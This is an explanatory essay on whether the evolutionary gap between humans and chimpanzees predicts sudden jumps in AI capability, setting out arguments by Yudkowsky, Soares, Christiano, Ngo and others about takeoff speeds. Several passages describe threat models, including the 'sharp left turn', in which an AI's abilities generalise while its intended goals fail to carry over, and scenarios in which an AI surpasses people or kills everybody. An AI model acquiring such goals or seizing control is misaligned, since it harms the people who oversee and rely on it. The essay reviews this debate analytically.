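# Does human evolution predict sudden jumps in AI capability? The genetic bottleneck argument and its critics

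## Background: how genes, brains, culture and AI training store what works

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only several million years ago, and their bodies and brains still follow much the same plan. Yet humans farm a large part of the planet's land and have walked on the moon, while chimpanzees live in forests that humans could clear. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a small biological change produced this enormous gain in capability, so AI research may run into similar sudden gains. The research group AI Impacts, which is unpersuaded, calls this the hominid variation argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what a human mind can). Defenders of the genetic bottleneck argument reply that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution.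 Animals learn a great deal in their lives, but almost all of it was lost at death until culture gave humans a way to pass learning on. These defenders hold that AI training doesn't lose learning in this way, so it can't make a similar gain by fixing the problem. Judging between the two arguments requires some knowledge of what a species keeps from one generation to the next, and of what an AI system keeps.

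### Learning inside evolution

Natural selection and learning in a brain both work by trial and correction, and learning runs inside natural selection. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls them the "outer" and "inner" algorithms in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In the outer algorithm, animals carry different genes, and the genes of those that leave more offspring become more common. The inner algorithm runs in the brain, which takes in sensations, sends commands to the muscles and changes with experience. Within-lifetime learning is what a brain picks up during its life, as opposed to what its genes supply.

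The common octopus shows how separate the two loops can be. Its genes have laid out its nervous system by the time it hatches, but it knows nothing about the seabed where it will settle. Over the next year or two it learns which crevices make safe dens and how to get at the meat in a clam. A female guards her eggs without feeding and dies at about the time they hatch. Her young inherit her genes but nothing she learned, so each has to learn about clams from the beginning. Because she lived long enough to breed, genes like hers become very slightly more common in the next generation, and that shift in gene frequencies is all that the outer loop keeps.

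Learning does affect the outer loop indirectly. If octopuses that learn quickly have more offspring, genes that help them learn quickly will spread over many generations. But the offspring inherit only a disposition to learn, and any technique an octopus has learned is lost when it dies.

A human generation goes through the same stages until near the end. A child in a farming village also starts with a brain laid out by her genes and learns for decades, and most of that learning disappears when she dies. Before then, however, she talks to her children, shows them how to do things and corrects them. They know when to sow because she told them, and they will add what they learn from bad harvests. This is cultural transmission, the passing of learned knowledge between individuals by imitation, teaching or language. Anthropologists call it cumulative culture when each generation builds on what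 it inherited, so that the result, such as wheat farming, exceeds what one individual could invent.

So a human society can store a discovery outside the discoverer's genes and brain. Octopuses are an extreme case, since some other animals do learn from their elders. Young chimpanzees watch their mothers crack nuts, and many songbirds learn their songs from older birds. Biologists disagree about how far any of this learning accumulates.

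The phrase "genetic bottleneck" refers here to the octopus's situation, in which genes pass to the next generation but learned knowledge does not. Population geneticists use the same phrase for something unrelated, a crash in numbers that leaves the survivors with little genetic variety, as when hunters reduced the northern elephant seal to perhaps a hundred animals or fewer in the nineteenth century. Within the AI debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use "narrow bottleneck" with a different emphasis in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean that natural selection has to specify a whole brain through a small genome. This limit on capacity would apply even to an animal that learned nothing.

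### How a language model is made

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a text continues. Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected arithmetic units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The weights store what the model has learned. They store nothing at first because they start as random numbers, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026).

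A procedure called gradient descent turns the random numbers into useful ones. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, a word or a piece of one). Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The software scores the error as −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. It then calculates, for every weight in the network, how the error would change if that weight were a little higher, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error:

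new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

If the step raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.21, the error falls to about 1.56. A single step makes almost no difference, so in practice the software repeats it a huge number of times, averaging over a large batch of text at each step.

The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, on text from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then changes the weights further. Developers may train the model on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the software adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences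 or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that a "student" can acquire some of what its "teacher" learned using much less computing power than the teacher needed. A training run is one complete process of adjusting a model's weights on data.

Once a model goes into use, its weights ordinarily stop changing. The user's text and the model's replies go into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Amodei spoke of windows of a million tokens. A model can learn, in the ordinary sense, within that window. For example, a model given the rules of an invented card game can play it. When the session ends, the window normally empties, and the next session starts from the same weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026,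 commercial assistants overwhelmingly did not update the weights and relied on the context window instead, with some carrying summaries over from one session to the next.

Developers can still use feedback from deployment to train their models further, but ordinary assistants lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* defines the term more strictly, as updating the weights from deployment, and suggests that long enough context windows might make this unnecessary. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares assistants without continual learning to a brain without a hippocampus, the structure that stores new memories quickly while the rest of the cortex changes slowly.

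### Two ways to line them up

In both biology and AI, a slow process shapes a faster one. It is much less clear which parts of biology correspond to which parts of AI, and a good deal of the disagreement about human evolution and AI arises because people match them differently.

The older analogy matches evolution to the training run. Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust many inner settings, without any understanding of them, until the outward behaviour works. The brain then corresponds to the trained model. Jacob Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes the mathematical case for this. Under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises most steeply. Gradient descent takes the same kind of step with far less computation. In this analogy, only what happens in the context window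 resembles an animal's learning.

Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that researchers write, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. In this analogy, researchers take the place of evolution. In a later essay, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes gave evolution a small role, comparing it to the automated search that researchers sometimes run over a few adjustable settings in their code.

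| In biology | Evolution as the training run | Evolution as the search over designs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent on the weights | Researchers devising and testing learning methods, with some automated tuning |
| Genome | The weights | The training code |
| Within-lifetime learning | What the model picks up in its context window | The training run |
| Adult | The model partway through a session | The trained model |

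This choice affects whether to expect a sudden jump. If evolution is the training run, a language model is in roughly the octopus's position, because it learns during a session and loses the learning afterwards. A method of keeping that learning might then produce a large gain at once. (An overhang is a stock of unused resources, like this one, that a small change could suddenly put to use.) If a lifetime of learning is the training run, developers save the results at the end and can copy them as often as they like, so the loss that made culture so valuable to humans does not arise in the same form.

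AI training doesn't closely match either evolution or a person's lifetime learning. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the model directly, while natural selection can only alter a genome, which then has to grow a brain. Byrnes adds that evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm from scratch, whereas people invent and write the learning algorithms in AI. These differences count against equating evolution with the training run. Comparing the training run to childhood also has problems, because a newborn's brain already has some built-in structure and a person learns to talk from far fewer words than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Amodei puts pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and learning in the context window somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. This is probably the fairest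 description of how these processes work, but it is the least useful for forecasting, since a process that lies between two others need not behave like either.

### Jumps, speed and the sharp left turn

Whether progress "jumps" depends on what is measured. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity when a single advance pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. It gives the size of the jump as the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. If the rating of the best chess program had been rising by 50 points a year and one new program added 300, the jump would be six years. AI Impacts gives the real example of chess software in 2007, which jumped by a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five when it wrote. The count leaves out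 measures that start from zero, because going from none of something to one would always count as infinitely many years of progress in the number that exist.

The method requires judgment in choosing what to measure and in extending the old trend. Both judgments matter as much for apes as for chess programs. The arrival of humans would look very different on a graph of brain size than on a graph of top travelling speed.

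Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using world output to judge the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. As AI Impacts records his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Christiano is therefore asking whether the world will spend several years in a middle range of growth that it has never seen, or skip that range.

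Yudkowsky objects that a jump in AI capability might never show up in output. He mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everybody within seconds. Neither doubling in Christiano's test would then happen, so the test could not classify what was plainly a jump in capability. The objection correctly shows that output is a poor way to detect one sort of jump, but it gives no reason to expect that sort.

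Christiano's use of "slow" to mean smooth has caused some confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" and "fast" for the calendar time between human-level and superintelligent AI, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* recounts. A smooth takeoff can be fast in Bostrom's sense, and *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively predicts that smooth takeoffs will be quicker on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski. In Tom Davidson's model, which that post discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years without a discontinuity. By contrast, the 2007 jump in chess was a real discontinuity but made little difference outside chess.

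The "sharp left turn", a term from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities start to work well far outside the domains of its training while its intended goals fail to carry over. The prediction about abilities is mainly about breadth, and Soares attaches no number of years to it. The prediction about goals is separable, because a system could make a ten-year jump on some measure with its goals intact, or acquire bad goals during steady progress. The idea also doesn't require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself using the abilities it gained from the last redesign. Soares observes that humans outstrip the other animals even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds to do this.

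## The case that human evolution predicts a jump: Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares both treat the rise of humans as evidence that AI could improve suddenly. Neither presents the argument as a formal proof, and its details have changed over the years. In its strongest form, the hominid variation argument has five steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The most obvious difference is size, since the human brain is three or four times larger.
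2. The two lineages have had only about five million years to diverge, whereas animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years.
3. Humans can nevertheless do things, such as landing on the moon, that are entirely out of a chimpanzee's reach.
4. Some small improvements to a mind must therefore cause enormous gains in what it can do.
5. This follows from the nature of intelligence and not from some quirk of natural selection. AI developers also improve their systems step by step, so they will probably come upon an improvement of this kind.

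Critics mostly accept the first three steps, at least roughly, but deny that the gap had such a small cause, or that the same cause could operate in AI. Some scientists, however, hold a view close to the fourth step. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, the developmental neuroscientist Jessica Cantlon argues that small, incremental changes in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence.

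### How a small change could have a large effect

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the appearance of early humans but have never seen an intelligence. The Believer expects brains that build on each other's ideas to work about a thousand times faster than natural selection. The Skeptic finds this absurd, because brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The Skeptic also argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

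The Believer replies that there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity", but isn't sure why. Learning during childhood might compound. Slightly better abstraction might let a mind reach good ideas far more quickly, or a brain might become powerful enough to control its own thinking. Thinking itself might also have a threshold, so that adding one missing part greatly increases what a mind can do. Yudkowsky doesn't choose between these explanations, although they would have different implications for AI. He also wrote the dialogue knowing that the Believer would turn out to be right. In the comments he said its main purpose was to counter "absurdity bias", the tendency to reject a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. One commenter observed that the story shows that radical change is possible without showing that it is probable, which seems fair.

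Yudkowsky writes in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold. Five million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the sum of many changes. In favour of a threshold, he cites the similar anatomy of the two brains and a sudden improvement in human artefacts some tens of thousands of years ago. He also admits that the missing part can't be literal, because natural selection can't build a working machine around a part that doesn't exist yet. If the decisive change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, he would not expect a similar jump in AI. He allows that the comparison might not apply at all to systems that people design.

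Yudkowsky and Soares later used nuclear fission to show how a gradual change can have an abrupt result. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they describe what happens as engineers add uranium to a pile. Each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron starts a chain that produces this many neutrons in total:

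1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* passes 1, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it, although nothing new happens to any individual atom. Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought *k* to 1.0006 in 1942, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would raise *k* above 1. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would allow a similar calculation for AI.

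### Rockets without selection for rocketry

Soares relies on the human case more heavily in his 2022 post on the sharp left turn. He expects some AI to become good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world more or less by itself, probably without training on its most impressive feats. His precedent is humans, whose brains natural selection shaped for other tasks but who still managed to build rockets and reach the moon, without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

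Soares offers a second piece of evidence to answer people who expect a gradual transition. They argue that before a small team has an AI capable of taking over, some larger body, such as a state, will have a slightly weaker one and use it to keep the balance. He replies that the arrival of humans put sharp kinks in the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. With machines, humans far outdo every other animal on all three.

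The timing of these kinks weakens the argument. Modern humans had existed for well over 100,000 years before any of them flew, and aircraft then overtook birds within a few decades, far too quickly for a change in the brain to be the cause. The curves therefore show how abruptly a species can pull ahead once it has accumulated enough knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence of what a small improvement to a brain can do.

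Soares also offers a reason why general ability should emerge at all. He calls good capabilities an "attractor well", meaning a region that many different starting points lead into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares the logic behind these lessons to arithmetic, whose few laws cover every case of people pooling and dividing apples. On this account, natural selection could reach general intelligence without foresight because many routes led there. He thinks humans have gone only a little way down the well, and that no similar well draws an AI's goals towards those its developers want.

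If the well exists, we have good reason to expect AI systems to acquire general ability eventually, but not necessarily suddenly, since a well can have gently sloping sides. Soares infers the suddenness from the human case, not from recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in *Hard Takeoff*, where he called the arrival of human intelligence a discontinuity in its own right.

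### Whether minds get harder to improve

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also uses human ancestry to ask whether minds become harder to improve as they get better. If every improvement took ten times as much work as the last, an AI that redesigned itself would soon stall. Yudkowsky finds no sign of such a slowdown among hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a small brain, and *Homo erectus*, then only 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He concedes that these are just names for points on a continuous record, but he thinks brain size, tools and the use of fire all appear to have advanced at a steady or slightly accelerating rate.

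He supports this reading with an argument about energy. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were no longer worth much, natural selection would favour the smaller brain, and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. But hominid brains kept growing, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

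Another argument uses the mathematics of how mutations spread. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s* in a population of *N*, then approximately:

chance of spreading to everyone = 2*s*

time to spread = 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and takes about 875 generations to spread. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

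This is a good argument about reproduction, but *s* doesn't measure thinking ability. A slightly cleverer hominid might have had many more children if everyone preferred the cleverest mate, and Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would exaggerate the returns. He also accepts that selection on intelligence probably intensified over time. If so, the record could show a lot of selection producing a large improvement, even if small changes didn't have outsized effects.

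Even if Yudkowsky is right about the returns, steady returns produce a straight line, not a jump. The jump in the 2013 paper comes from self-improvement. Natural selection worked on hominid brains from outside, whereas an AI could use each gain in intelligence to make the next. *Hard Takeoff* models constant effort as *y* = *mt*, where *y* is capability, *t* is time and *m* is the rate of return. If the system uses its gains to improve itself further, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives exponential growth, *y* = e^(*mt*). A commenter pointed out that *m* could take any value, so the equation does not determine whether growth is fast or slow. Yudkowsky declined to make quantitative predictions. This version of the argument therefore depends on recursive self-improvement, which Soares's version does not require.

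### From natural selection to engineers

Soares lists three replies he often hears to the human example. One is that natural selection "wasn't optimizing very intelligently", so its history is a poor guide to engineering. Yudkowsky had already used this point in 2013 to support his own argument. Engineers can plan ahead and hold a whole design in mind, so they can build things that natural selection almost never produces, such as freely rotating wheels. Yudkowsky concludes that no part of developing intelligence should be harder for engineers than it was for evolution, although evolution had a long head start.

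He then imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach the level of modern humans. Most of the machinery in a human brain is also in a chimpanzee's, so the engineers would already have built most of what they needed, and human intelligence would be the "icing". Yudkowsky allows that the early stages might be far easier for engineers than for evolution and the last stage only slightly easier, but sees no evidence for such a pattern. If the last stage did take ninety years, he would infer that researchers had matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like one.

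Language models fit that last description fairly well. They learned from human writing and could discuss chemistry without first going through an ape-like stage. The argument about cake and icing has little force for them because they acquire abilities in such a different order.

The role of brain size in the argument has also changed. The 2025 supplement describes human brains as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware, and raises the question of whether AI needs only another three- or fourfold increase in size. It then lists 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) for the full version of OpenAI's GPT-2, 175 billion for GPT-3 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is about five fourfold increases, so quadrupling a model is evidently not enough by itself to repeat the human leap. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought the difference between humans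 and chimpanzees was almost certainly mostly in the brain's algorithms. He reasoned that if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. This earlier position is more careful, but it weakens the first step of the argument, because brains that look alike may work quite differently.

AI development also differs from human evolution in that developers can copy one another, as the economist Robin Hanson stressed in his debates with Yudkowsky. Chimpanzees could not catch up with humans because hominid mutations never entered their gene pool. Yudkowsky accepted that a great deal depends on this difference. If AI projects share their methods freely, even very rapid progress need not put one system far ahead of the rest.

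### The objection that culture did it

The most serious reply on Soares's list is that humans overtook other animals by inventing culture. AI begins inside an existing culture, so it can't gain the same advantage by inventing one. The remaining reply is that humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend. Soares declines to argue with any of these replies in the post. He comments only that failing to believe in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it, which doesn't answer someone who doubts that the problem exists. He acknowledges that he is summarising his view instead of defending it.

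Yudkowsky had given a fuller answer in 2013, as a chain of objections and replies. He begins by granting that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. To the extent that these advantages explain the moon landing, better individual brains explain less of it. He replies that culture needs suitable brains. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

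That reply leaves open the possibility that learning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be barely over this threshold. Speech is slow and loses much of what the speaker knows, whereas AIs might copy themselves and pass on complete skills. But he acknowledges that the first small step might have been worth more than all the later ones. A thousand people who share 1% of what they learn could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand perfect sharers might not outdo a hundred million people who share 1%. He cites the printing press as a counterexample, since it improved an existing ability to share knowledge and seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing had.

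Yudkowsky ends up willing to believe that hominids crossed real thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that every large one is in the past, because people still can't rewrite their own mental code or run their minds on extra hardware. This position is reasonable, but it differs from the argument he set out to defend. If culture explains most of the human advantage, the human record shows that one large threshold existed, but not that small improvements to a mind have huge effects. The case for other thresholds then has to rest on what computers can do that brains can't.

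In a follow-up post, also from 2022, Soares adds culture to the argument. A huge share of what modern humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks, not their genomes. Natural selection directly shaped only the genomes, so most of the gain built up outside them. He likewise expects many of AI's gains to come from outside gradient descent. The comparison works only if training, like evolution, leaves most learning outside what it adjusts. This can't simply be assumed, because training adjusts a model's weights and, as the previous section explained, stores what the model learns there.

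### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares opened *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*. The supplement still treats the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of at least one threshold in intelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares now state that the changes in the human lineage were not sudden. In their account, brains gradually grew bigger and better, and this still produced a huge gap in ability. This largely answers the objection that human brains may have evolved on trend, because the argument requires a jump only in ability.

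Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what pushed humans past the threshold. It may have been communication, the grasp of abstract ideas that made communication so valuable, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Without knowing which, they can't tell how close an AI is to a threshold of its own. They also make a large concession to the culture objection. Language and science may have transformed human life, but there is "no guarantee" that either will act as a threshold for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

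Yudkowsky and Soares instead suggest that AI might leap ahead at other thresholds, either when it gains better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, or when AIs can build smarter AIs. These suggestions may be right, but they depend on facts about AI. The human precedent shows little more than that a last missing piece sometimes matters a great deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is decently likely, but their book's case for catastrophe does not depend on one. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one could leave little time to respond. They compare waiting to act until AI slightly exceeds humans at every mental task to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the moon.

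## The reply that evolution was not selecting for general ability: Christiano and Ngo

Christiano grants that a fairly simple change to something like a chimpanzee could have made it enormously better at technology, but he doesn't think this reveals much about intelligence. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on whether AI will transform the world gradually or suddenly, he attributed the human jump to what natural selection had rewarded before it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined this explanation at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and named it the changing selection pressures argument.

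The argument starts from the claim that a chimpanzee's chances of leaving offspring depend on things like finding food and keeping its place in the group, and hardly at all on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. The two sets of skills must overlap somewhat, or natural selection would never have produced humans. But the overlap is small enough that easy improvements in the second set could have gone unused for millions of years.

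Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for general ability, even though intelligence has turned out to be extremely good for human fitness. Natural selection never favours a skill because an animal's distant descendants will need it. It also acts on individuals, whereas the benefits of intelligence go largely to groups. A woman who teaches her neighbours a better way to catch fish feeds their children as well as her own, so she gains little advantage over them in leaving descendants.

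When conditions change, a skill that hardly mattered can become very important. Selection then begins to act on it, and it can improve very quickly because the easy improvements are still available. Christiano's general rule is that an optimising process steadily improves its target, while anything else can change abruptly. For example, a carmaker that cuts fuel consumption by a few per cent each year might halve the luggage space in a single redesign.

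AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If general reasoning makes a system more useful, they will pursue it while it is still crude, and give up some speed or spend more money to get it. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. He adds that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and thinks even this version would radically transform the world.

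Christiano also puts a limit on how much the human case can prove. Suppose his explanation had a 50% chance of being right before anyone looked at chimpanzees. A gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees would then have had at least a 50% chance of appearing even if intelligence improves smoothly, so finding it can at most double the odds that intelligence improves in jumps. If the explanation had only a 10% chance, the gap could raise those odds up to tenfold. Yudkowsky later objected that explanations that explain away the few awkward cases tend to deserve low probability. But this one has some basis, since chimpanzees plainly don't depend on science to survive.

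AI Impacts answers the hominid variation argument in much the same way. Evolution was optimising for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear whether humans improved on earlier hominids by an unusual amount by that standard. Selecting directly for human-like success could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and somewhat weaker versions of human abilities. AI Impacts also doubts that bigger brains point to a jump. If extra hardware brought unusually large gains, AI developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they reached any given level of capability. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes at something evolution had plausibly been selecting for, even indirectly.

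### Could chimpanzees easily have had culture?

Ngo finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He thinks it depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which he gives a 50% probability. He focuses on culture because so much intellectual work builds on what other people know. The second claim is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he gives 30%. He stresses that both numbers are rough.

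In the discussion under his post, Ngo explained that a "simple" change is one that moderately strong selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, a small fraction of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Christiano supposes that such changes existed and would have been an easy gain, but that evolution didn't make them. If there were no such changes, culture might have come only with a sudden breakthrough, even if evolution had been selecting for it.

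If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. One reader pointed out that this leaves an 85% chance that Christiano's argument fails, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that a reply to a reply can't change one's view of the original question very much, because by that stage most of the relevant considerations are no longer being discussed. He was right not to treat the 85% as the probability of a jump, since AI progress could be smooth for reasons unrelated to chimpanzees.

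Ngo then considers why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching.

| Main reason other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may rise sharply once the supporting skills are good enough |
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | The human jump reflects evolution's target, as Christiano argues |
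| Cultural skills are too complex to acquire without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Developers may add some skills very quickly once the prerequisites exist |

He therefore gives more than half of his credence to explanations on which the jump is partly due to the nature of the skills. He supports the view that culture is of little use to most animals by citing evidence that knowledge accumulates much faster when individuals copy one another more accurately. Culture may also be more useful in larger groups. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar has linked the growth of human brains to the demands of living in such groups.

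The explanation that suits Christiano has a good mechanism. Language takes at least two participants, so the first animal able to talk would gain nothing from it. Listeners also have to worry about lies, and an honest speaker may get nothing in return. But chimpanzees and other animals behave altruistically in some ways despite similar obstacles, perhaps because altruism began among relatives and spread. The biologist Kevin Laland has suggested that language also began among relatives. If an early form of culture would have been even more valuable than altruism, its absence is hard to explain. Ngo still gives the explanation that suits Christiano the most weight, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

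The remaining explanation is the hardest to assess, because nobody knows how complex these skills are. The recursive grammar of human language might have needed elaborate new adaptations, or it might reflect patterns of thought that already existed. Infants' sophisticated ability to acquire language may have depended on earlier selection for general intelligence.

Ngo's clearest test is a thought experiment in which a breeder starts with monkeys and keeps selecting those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would reach one much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump. Nobody could carry out the experiment, and neither of them has direct evidence.

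Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo was wrong to treat the absence of culture as an oversight by evolution. Shah compared evolution to a physicist who learns abstract algebra on reaching a problem that requires it. Years of physics make the algebra easy, so a graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a jump, while a graph of their skill at physics would not. The jump appears because the physicist had been aiming at physics, not because they had studied badly. Likewise, Shah argued, people could be as clumsy as evolution and still produce smooth progress, as long as they kept selecting AI systems for usefulness. His example shows how a jump can arise without any mistake in the process behind it, but it doesn't show that AI developers will keep selecting for the right thing, which is what Ngo doubts most about AI.

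### What AI developers could miss

Whole research fields can overlook good ideas for long periods. Ngo's example is AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* set out the limits of simple ones. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI developers at least have humans as an example to imitate, but this has taught them little about how human intelligence works.

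Finding an overlooked idea need not cause a jump, and Ngo expected Christiano to point out that large discontinuities are rare in other technologies. Ngo replied that AI may be a special case because people design modern systems only at a high level and leave the details to an optimising program, such as gradient descent. Progress therefore depends heavily on computing power as well as ideas, and the size of a jump depends on how the two combine.

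If they are substitutes, an insight matters less as computing power grows. Suppose computing power doubles every year and a system's capability is proportional to it. An insight that adds 10 points to a system scoring 10 is worth a year of progress, but the same insight added to a system scoring 1,000 is worth about five days. If they are complements, an insight matters more when there is more computing power for it to use. Suppose the old method's capability rises with the square root of computing power, while a new method's rises in direct proportion:

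- With 100 units of computing power, the new method raises capability from 10 to 100. The old method would have needed 10,000 units to do that, or about 6.6 more years.
- With 10,000 units, it raises capability from 100 to 10,000. The old method would have needed 100 million units, or about 13.3 more years.

In the second example, finding the insight later doubles the jump. Ngo thought insights and computing power used to be closer to substitutes in AI, because researchers built a lot of specialised knowledge into their programs. By 2020 they were relying more on general methods whose main merit was making good use of computing power. Complements therefore seemed more plausible to him, though he remained very uncertain. Even with complements, delay makes the jump larger in years only if the new method gains more from extra computing power than the old one does. An insight that doubled the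 value of every unit of computing power would be worth one year whenever it came.

Relying on optimisers creates two further problems. Researchers don't understand in detail what the optimiser has built, so they may have poor intuitions about which high-level changes would help. They may also be unable to express what they want as a training target. Ngo calls the result "capabilities misspecification", meaning that the system acquires abilities somewhat different from those its developers intended. For example, developers might train on the difficult tasks that are easiest to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as he thought had happened with GPT-3.

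This is probably Ngo's best objection, because it follows from Christiano's own rule. If developers train a model to predict text and hope it will learn to do research, they are optimising text prediction. Research ability is a by-product and could change abruptly, as technological ability did in hominids. Christiano had already accepted that something similar often happens within a single training process. He denied that it happens to the field as a whole, presumably because developers can compare finished systems and invest in the useful ones. Ngo conceded that this had been true so far but doubted it would last.

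In a footnote, though, Ngo gives a good reason to expect smooth progress in usefulness. An animal has to be competent at everything its survival requires, whereas people can make up for what an AI system lacks. A program that is excellent at half a job can be very useful if someone else does the other half.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the case of the cheetah

In September 2021 Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay section by section, and the two argued about it afterwards. They returned to human evolution that November, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the exchanges.

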